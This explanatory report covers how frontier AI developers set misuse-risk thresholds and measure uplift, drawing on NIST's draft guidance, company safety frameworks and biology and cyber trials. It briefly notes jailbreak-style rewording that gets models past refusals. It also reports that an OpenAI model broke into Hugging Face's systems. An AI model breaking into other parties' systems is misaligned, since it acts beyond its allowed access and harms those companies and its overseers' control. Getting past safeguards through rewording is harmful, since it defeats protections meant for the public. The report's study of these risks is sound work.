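# Practical obstacles to meeting misuse-risk objectives at frontier AI developers: cost, measurement and organisation

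## What misuse guidance asks of developers

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models are general-purpose, so one that helps a programmer find a bug in her own code can also help a thief find one in a bank's. Over the past few years, governments and standards bodies have asked these companies to work out how people might misuse their models, measure the danger, guard against it, watch for misuse after release and show how they have done all this. The clearest statement of these requests is NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary draft guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards.

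### Four basic terms

*Misuse risk* is the probability that people deliberately use a model to cause harm, combined with the size of that harm. Someone who has a model write a thousand scam emails will probably do some damage, though not much. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon is much less likely to succeed but could kill a great many people. Misuse risk includes both cases, but not a model mistakenly telling a parent the wrong drug dose, because nobody intended that harm.

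*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models, tools and sources. If a library book explains how to pick a common lock, a model that gives the same instructions adds almost no risk. A model that can identify a burglar's mistake from a photograph of his half-picked lock adds some, because the book can't provide that help.

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model's dangerous abilities from reaching people who would misuse them. A common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks those that look harmful, such as one for help making a nerve agent. Sometimes it also blocks a legitimate request, such as a toxicologist's question, and this error is called a false refusal.

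*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them, including a thief, can run the model on their own servers without the developer's safeguards, such as the classifier. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (these are "open" models), and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### A draft that never became final

NIST wrote AI 800-1 in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, dates the first draft to 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. President Trump revoked the order five days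 later, but NIST kept the comment period on the second draft open until 15 March 2025.

No final version appears to have followed. A December 2025 copy of Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the close of that consultation as the last event. NIST also still called the document "Draft NIST AI 800-1" when it listed the inputs for a planned set of AI security controls, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal agencies. NIST could have published a final text quietly, but it announced both drafts and would probably have announced a final version too.

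The office that wrote the drafts has since changed its name twice. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) presented Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement that appears in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In 2026, an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

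Its work has moved towards testing. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes guidelines and best practices, but most of it concerns evaluations of US models, under voluntary agreements with their developers, and of rival countries' models. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. In May 2026 it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) presents this as a turn away from the administration's hands-off policy. The centre also still writes guidance. Its latest, which ExecutiveGov described in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents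 that take uninstructed actions during training and testing. The January 2025 draft remains the office's most detailed guidance on people who deliberately misuse a model.

### The seven objectives

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has seven objectives, which are outcomes to aim for. The institute suggests practices for each objective, and a developer who uses a different approach should document why it works at least as well.

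| Objective | One thing a developer would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, write threat profiles: who might misuse the model, through which chain of tasks, with what harm |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Decide in advance what to do if tests show that the planned protections fall short |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Require two people to act together before anyone can reach the weights |
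| 4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Test the model on tasks that resemble the steps towards real harm |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Delay or narrow a release if the remaining risk is too high |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Scan usage automatically and have people check what the scan flags |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish a transparency report with each major new version |

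Each objective builds on the one before it. Suppose a developer expects its next model to be good at finding security holes in software. It first looks at how people have used "proxy models", which are models already on the market with similar abilities. A criminal gang and a hostile state would use the same ability differently, so the developer writes a separate threat profile for each. These profiles determine what the developer tests, and the tests should include red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. The developer then decides whether to release the model, wait, or give access to only a few users, based on the residual risk, which is the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place. An ability that nobody thought of at the start may never be tested.

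### What the institute concedes

Section 4 of the draft is a list of seven challenges, and they fall on exactly the steps that the objectives depend on.

The developer has to forecast a model's abilities before training it. More data, computing power and parameters tend to make a model better, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that they predict particular abilities only imprecisely and that their relation to misuse is uncertain. General-purpose models also end up in products that their developers never considered, which makes it hard to know when a list of threat profiles is long enough.

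The developer then has to measure how much its model would help an attacker. It may not have an attacker's time, equipment or niche expertise, and it cannot ethically replicate some attacks, such as making a volatile substance or intimate images of a real person, to find out whether the model helps. Knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is closely guarded, so the company may not be able to hire or consult people who could judge the results. Success at one task may also reveal little about success at a similar one. Even an accurate measure of the model's abilities would not be enough to determine the risk, because serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks and the model helps with only a few. The rest require laboratories, materials and ways of distributing the product. Controls on physical materials may do more to determine the danger than the model does.

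The institute describes safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle". For example, some models refuse a harmful request but comply once the user rewords it or adds some text. In January 2025, few techniques existed for judging whether a safeguard was adequate under real conditions.

In a footnote, the institute writes that some objectives "may be difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science", and that in those cases the practices move a developer towards the objective but do not ensure that it gets there. The footnote does not identify these objectives. This makes a developer's work harder to judge, because a company that falls short can cite the state of the science whether or not that was the reason.

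The institute's main remedy for this uncertainty is a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it may actually face. The buffer should be larger where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less reliable, and it should allow for techniques that attackers will learn after release. This is sensible engineering practice, but developers have to choose the size of the buffer using the same weak measurements that made it necessary. An engineer who doubles the thickness of a beam, by contrast, knows roughly what load it will carry.

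### Should guidance ask for less, or for more?

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 members, wrote to the institute about the first draft. It welcomed the list of challenges but argued that the institute had not followed through on its own admissions. SIIA said that if no technical guidance exists for a practice, the institute should label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance will come. In a summary, Abbate and Lekas, who signed the letter, asked the institute to separate what developers can reasonably do today from what has to wait for research.

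SIIA's underlying worry is that a voluntary practice nobody can yet carry out well may become a legal duty, because legislators borrow from NIST, as they did for Colorado's AI law. It thought Objective 5 extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for one that publishes its weights, since people would come to expect that "managing" risk means reducing it to zero. It also feared that Objective 7, on disclosure, would expose companies to lawsuits and give attackers a roadmap. The first fear is about how others will read the text, because the institute never asks for zero risk. It measures residual risk against the developer's own tolerance and states that its practices cannot guarantee that no misuse will occur. The fear about disclosure is better founded, because the institute asks companies to share as much detail about safeguards as they can without making them ineffective,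 and nobody has a good way to tell how much that is.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all train frontier models, but it is hard to find a comment on the draft from any of them in its own name. Any of them may have filed one in docket NIST-2025-0001, which the Federal Register notice gives for the second draft. Industry has made its public case through associations such as SIIA and the AI Alliance. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

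The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, commented on the same first draft as SIIA. It agreed with SIIA that measurements of capability may be too uncertain to guide action, and it found the draft's language too optimistic. But it drew the opposite conclusion, that wide release may be inappropriate if a developer cannot tell how dangerous a powerful model is.

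MIRI also noticed that cheap tests can err in either direction. The institute's example of a misleading result is a cheap test that makes a model look dangerous until a more realistic test clears it. A cheap test can also make a dangerous model look harmless, particularly when testers put little effort into elicitation (getting the model's best performance). In the second draft, the institute keeps the one-sided example and even suggests using inexpensive automated tests to indicate that a model *lacks* dangerous capabilities, which is the use MIRI had warned about. However, the institute also tells testers to elicit the model's best performance and to allow for attackers who would try harder. Whether a cheap test is safe to rely on depends on how seriously the developer takes these instructions.

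MIRI wanted outsiders to review, and ideally set, the level of risk a company may accept, and it wanted that level expressed in numbers. Its example was a promise not to deploy a model in a way that carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to more than 1,000 deaths. It conceded that no good method exists for telling whether a developer has crossed such a threshold. To establish by experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a single disaster (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is roughly 0.05), and no company will ever have that record. For the most severe risks, MIRI therefore asked for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a stated level, and for independent experts to assess it. A safety case draws on the same imperfect tests, but it puts the burden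 of proof on the developer, which may not release the model if the tests are inconclusive.

SIIA and MIRI disagree more about this than about the science. The label "aspirational" would describe many practices accurately, but it would not make a model safe to release, and a developer could treat it as permission to release the model without the missing evidence.

The changes between the drafts mostly favoured SIIA's position. The NIST announcement lists more emphasis on marginal risk and more attention to open models and to other companies in the supply chain, all of which SIIA had asked for. Under Practice 2.1 in the first draft, to judge by the headings in MIRI's letter, developers were to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable. Under Practice 2.1 in the second, they match expected capabilities to mitigations, and the organisation's "risk tolerances" are one consideration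 in doing so. The practices do not include the firm limits MIRI wanted, under which a company commits to halt development or restrict release at a given capability. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) proposed five further changes that March, starting with risk thresholds.

SIIA had also wanted NIST's AI safety consortium, a body of companies and universities, to work on the draft before publication. There is little evidence that it did. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency has shared no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, and in May 2026 the consortium dropped "safety" from its name as well.

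### Where the work is now compulsory

EU law requires much of the same work. The AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these duties. Companies that sign it must write a framework for managing severe risks, test their models against it and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must comply with the Act some other way. Some US states, including California and New York, have also passed laws on frontier developers.

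Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so European regulators face the same immature science that the American institute described in its footnote, but they can now fine a company for a weak evaluation.

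### How far to trust claims of difficulty

Lobbying comments are good evidence of what an organisation objects to, but not of how hard the work is. SIIA's letter contains no cost figure and no example of a company that tried a practice and failed. MIRI, which has a cause to advance, includes no measurements in its letter either.

Developers' reports on their own models are more useful, mainly for what the companies admit in them. When a company writes that its tests could not rule out a dangerous ability, or that outsiders broke its safeguard, the admission is usually believable because it goes against the company's own interest. However, a claim that a model is dangerously capable can also serve as advertising. Reassurance in the same report deserves less weight because the company chose the tests and decided which results to publish.

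Testing by outsiders is the best evidence where it exists, provided the testers had enough time and access. They can get most of what they need from an open model by downloading it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released its weights in June 2026, according to CAISI's NIST page. To test the safeguards around a closed frontier model, outsiders generally need access from the company they are checking, and CAISI's agreements with American companies are voluntary.

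## Deciding which threats matter and where to set thresholds

A developer has to begin this work before the model exists. It forecasts what the model will be able to do, writes down who could misuse it and how, estimates how likely and how bad the harm would be, and decides what level of ability, called a *capability threshold*, will require stronger protection. Frontier developers publish their thresholds in *safety frameworks*, which are company policies that state what protections each capability requires.

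### Forecasting from models already on the market

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks a developer to study how often people misuse similar released models, how useful those models are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. The developer should also study weaker models, because if one already helps with a harm, the developer should test a stronger model for that harm early. If the forecast doesn't rule out that the model will need extra protection, the developer should test more often during training and plan for more safeguards. It can also let experts experiment with unfinished versions of the model, since they may find uses that nobody had listed.

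Even with forecasts of this kind, a company can decide very late. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that tests of its upcoming model Astra "over the past few days" had shown large advances in hacking ability. It had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the highest level in its framework. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI based this decision on tests of a model it had already built, whatever it had forecast before training.

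### A threat profile with numbers

Besides the attacker, the chain of tasks and the harm, a threat profile should record how much the model helps with each task. Suppose a developer writes one for a small group without specialist training that wants to release a dangerous pathogen. The group must choose the pathogen, obtain it, grow it, prepare it for release and release it. Suppose also that it has a 30% chance of succeeding at each step, and that a single failure ends the project. Its chance of completing all five steps is

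0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243,

or about 0.24%. Now suppose the model is so good at troubleshooting laboratory work that the group's chance of growing the pathogen rises to 90%. The total becomes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.00729, or about 0.73%. Tripling the chance at one step triples the chance of the whole project, whichever step it is.

The model adds much less risk if one of the other steps is much harder. Suppose that suppliers check their customers carefully, so the group has only a 1% chance of obtaining the pathogen, and the model can't help with that step. The group's overall chance of success is then 0.0081% without the model, about 1 in 12,000, and 0.0243% with it, about 1 in 4,100. The model still triples the risk, but it adds only 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.49 in the earlier case. If a thousand such groups tried, the model would lead to an average of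 about five extra attacks in the earlier case and fewer than 0.2 in this one.

The hard step also keeps the group's overall chance of success from rising above 1%, even if a model makes the group perfect at everything else. This is why the institute tells developers to account for physical barriers, and why a claim that a model "triples the risk" means little without the starting figure. This limit no longer applies if the model also helps with the hard step, for instance by finding a supplier that doesn't check.

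### Where the numbers come from

The institute suggests using real data, case studies and expert opinion, and it accepts estimates in words or numbers. Online fraud happens every day, so there is plenty of data on it. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that the estimates rest mostly on expert judgement, sometimes supplemented by an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people working with and without the model.

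Small disagreements about each step compound into large disagreements about the whole chain. An expert who gives the group a 20% chance at each of the five steps arrives at an overall chance of 0.03%. A colleague who says 40% arrives at 1%, 32 times as high, though each might find the other's estimate for any one step reasonable. Experts can also disagree about how to calculate the overall chance. The calculation above allows one attempt at each step. If the group can try each step three times, with an independent 30% chance each time, it has a 66% chance of getting through each step and a 12% chance of completing the project, about fifty times the original figure.

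Experts can't easily settle these arguments by looking at past attacks, because they can interpret the same case differently. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts in the 1990s to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. One expert may take this as evidence that the laboratory work is very hard even for people with resources, while another may conclude that the cult lacked the practical advice that a good model could now give.

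The institute also wants developers to compare their past predictions with the harm that released models caused. This works for common crimes but not for rare disasters. Even the expert who puts the group's chance at 1% would expect twenty attempts to all fail about four times in five, so developers would learn little from a decade without a disaster.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a company that sees closely guarded information about weapons may be unable to publish what outsiders would need to check its estimates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons and instead lists them for further research. OpenAI plans to consult the US government about them because of "the complexity of classified information handling".

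### The baseline moves when a competitor releases a model

Developers are supposed to estimate marginal risk, so they have to account for what attackers can already get elsewhere, including other companies' models. In the five-step example, suppose a competitor has already released a model that gives the group an 80% chance of growing the pathogen. The overall risk is then already 0.65%, and a new model that raises that chance to 90% adds only 0.08 percentage points. The same model would have added 0.49 points if it had been released first.

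This lets risk build up without anyone appearing responsible for it. Suppose three companies release models in turn, raising the group's chance of succeeding at that step from 30% to 50%, then to 70%, then to 90%. Each can truthfully claim to have added only 0.16 percentage points to the overall risk, although together they have tripled it.

One remedy is to freeze the baseline. OpenAI measures how much its models help novices relative to the tools available in 2021. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures one of its thresholds against a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. A frozen baseline stops the drift, but it becomes more artificial every year. It also overstates how much safer withholding a model would make the world when an equally good one is freely available.

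Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models add little to a danger that already exists. If it relies heavily on that argument, its public risk report must compare its models and protections with its competitors'. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the marginal risk is small.

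### What the companies' thresholds actually require

Company frameworks cover far fewer threats than the institute's draft, which includes sexual images of real people made without their consent. OpenAI sets thresholds only where it sees a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do in 2021, and immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability behind the harm. This condition is practical, but a danger can go without a threshold because nobody yet knows how to test for it. An essay, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that this version of the framework downgraded or excluded key risk areas and that its list of changes was incomplete.

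The companies' thresholds are easiest to compare for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy describes its two thresholds as "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production. Their short labels are CB-1 and CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, traces the CB-2 label to one of Anthropic's reports on a new model. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the wording below is from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

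| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or (without human help) complete all the laboratory work for a new or regulated one | Not stated |
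| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team | Design and use a new weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated |

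OpenAI's lower threshold, High, covers *creating* the threat, while Anthropic's similar threshold, CB-1, covers making or obtaining a weapon and also *using* it. A model that helps a student grow a pathogen but doesn't help release it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the five-step calculation because it refers to expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. It therefore depends most on numbers that experts can't agree on.

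The companies also disagree about which threats need a threshold. OpenAI has two for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, although it notes that its policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important.

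### Why Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous

Anthropic's framework began in 2023 as a set of if-then rules: if a model crossed a threshold, the company would apply stricter protections. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

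Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about biology is not the same as making a weapon. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it had only a weak case to make to them because it was uncertain about the risk itself.

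Anthropic had run into a related problem earlier. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level, measured in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it never designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates in October 2024.

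These admissions are embarrassing for Anthropic, but they also helped it justify a looser policy. The ambiguity in biology is a good reason to distrust quick tests, but a clearer threshold might still have been possible.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as though it has. Anthropic has done this in cases of real doubt. In May 2025 it gave some of its models a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes classifiers that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model in August 2026. It tightened security, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions during training and testing, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

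The advantage is that the developer needs much less evidence. Showing that a model really helps people make a weapon may take a laboratory trial lasting months, but a set of quick tests that the model passes is enough to show that the developer can no longer rule this out. The developer can then start protecting against the threat before anyone has settled the question. In Astra's case the caution was justified, at least by OpenAI's own tests, because the company concluded after further evaluations that the model did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September).

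If the model is harmless, the protection is wasted. Scientists have legitimate questions refused, and researchers inside the company lose time. Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as "reasonable" but gives no figure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It took these measures partly because of doubts about Astra and partly because another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

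As a precaution, a developer may treat a threshold as crossed, but it must then consider the next one. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, when the company upgraded a model to ASL-3, it also had to confirm in a follow-up assessment that the model didn't need still stronger protection. The approach therefore works only while the next set of protections exists and the company can afford it. At the top level, that set may not exist. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it warned that some of the protections it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide, and it dropped its pledge to pause. Without those protections, treating a threshold as crossed means stopping work, which gives a company a strong reason to decide that it can rule the danger out after all.

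### Are the thresholds too easy to reinterpret?

Critics object that words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave the decision to the company that wants to sell the model. In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post about the October 2024 version, one critic complained that the red lines had become "more implicit and ambiguous". The critic said employees now designed the tests as they went along and sent the results to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release. A reply pointed out that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests, so a reader can't work out what result would count as "meaningful" help.

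Two events from 2026 support the critics. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help a team backed by experts to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19's. A model that greatly helps such a team without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern", and according to ConductAtlas it regards the change as a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but as the example shows, it could also change whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold.

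The other event is OpenAI's response to Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified protections good enough for that level. In August it paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls and continued the rest. This is consistent with the framework if the new controls counted as good enough for Critical, but OpenAI itself decided whether they did. By then it was also rewriting the framework.

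Developers answer that a fixed test would be worse. In the notes on its 2024 changes, Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which isn't about misuse, originally referred to two years of progress in one year. The company revised it in April, after readers noted that the wording could be clearer, and again in July, writing that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to change the rules, but concedes that people could easily have got the impression that it had made a binding promise.

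The developers are right that tests need to change, but a company could choose new tests for every model and still publish, before running them, which results would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately like third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki links values below 0.8 to major advances in hacking and mathematics. Developers would agree not to go below a certain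 value until they could better understand and monitor their models. He concedes that companies use different test data and that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks. A model could also become more dangerous without moving closer to the limit, because reasoning for longer can make it more capable without changing its perplexity.

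## Measuring whether a model really helps an attacker

Most thresholds in company frameworks depend on *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful or closely related task with the model than without it. Because developers can't ask people to build a weapon or rob a bank, they measure uplift on a similar but safe task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to costlier, more precise ones if the first results are inconclusive or point to a risk. Frontier models now do so well on the cheap tests that most of the debate is about the costlier ones.

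### Question sets

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, developed one such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. A developer can run an existing set on every new model quickly and without specialists, but writing the questions is expensive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates that the virology set cost about $400,000 and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million.

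A question set is most useful when it is much easier than the harmful task. A model that can't explain why a cell culture died is unlikely to guide a beginner through growing a virus, so a low score is good evidence that the model isn't dangerous in that way. A high score is much less informative, just as passing the written part of a driving test doesn't show that someone can drive safely. A model may also score well because it saw the questions during training, so the institute asks developers to measure the overlap between the questions and the training data.

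Many of these sets are now too easy for the latest models. When SecureBio gave parts of the virology test to three dozen leading experts, they averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. If a developer's next model scores 70%, the developer learns almost nothing more about the danger, because the test already couldn't rule it out. METR notes that models beat most biology sets within months, so even a set that costs millions is useful for ruling out danger only briefly. A harder set would help for a while, but the main uncertainty now is whether a person could act on the answers, which a question set can't test.

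### Expert probing and simulated tasks

A biosecurity specialist who plays the attacker, asks follow-up questions and grades the answers may discover kinds of help that a fixed list of questions doesn't cover. Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 two scientists at RAND, an American think-tank, showed that commercially available models could assist with the hardest stage of a procedure for making poliovirus.

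Expert probing needs scarce specialists for each new model. It can also exaggerate the danger from beginners, who may not ask precise questions or notice wrong answers as an expert does, so it is better evidence about trained attackers. For the same reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices do.

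In a simulated task, the model carries out work rather than answering a question. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models software tools and tests them on work that combines biology and programming, such as designing DNA fragments or writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. These simulations cost less than laboratory work and involve no dangerous material, but they don't test hands-on skills such as pipetting or keeping cells alive.

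Simulations are more realistic for hacking, because a real attack also takes place on computers. Testers use a *cyber range*, a closed network of machines built for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing frontier models, has one in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Testers can count how many steps a model completes on average or how often it completes them all, and the two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step and stops when it fails. It will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9³²). At 95% per step it will finish in 19% of attempts, and at 98% in 52%. A small gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that finishes half the time, so a developer shouldn't be very reassured when a model completes most of the steps and then fails.

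Success on a range can overstate what a model would do in the real world. The people who build a range have to leave at least one way through it, while a company's network may not have one. If the range has no security staff, there is nobody to notice the intrusion and lock the attacker out, so the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. A range also leaves out what comes after the break-in, such as turning access into money or physical damage. A model that completes a range could probably attack a similar network that nobody was monitoring, but the result is little evidence that it could attack a well-defended one.

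A range usually tests a model working alone. To measure how much models help people, the UK institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial with 157 participants of differing skill. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they worked on challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half with AI tools and half without. Trials like this are easier to run than biology trials because participants need a computer and a practice target rather than a laboratory.

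### The largest laboratory trial

For biological weapons, the most realistic public evidence comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants.

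Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that doesn't cause disease. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The other two tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring RNA. The researchers told participants only the goal of each task, so they had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

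Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive but not statistically significant trend. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is weaker because it excludes people who dropped out, whose reasons may have differed between the two groups. The researchers also split the last four tasks into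 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except one. This is evidence that models get people further, but an attacker would have to finish the work to have a weapon.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or increased it more than two and a half times. The researchers put the probability that the models helped at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion rate, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The 1.4 also can't be multiplied across the three core tasks; in the same analysis,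 they estimated the effect on the core sequence as a whole at 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

### How many people a trial needs

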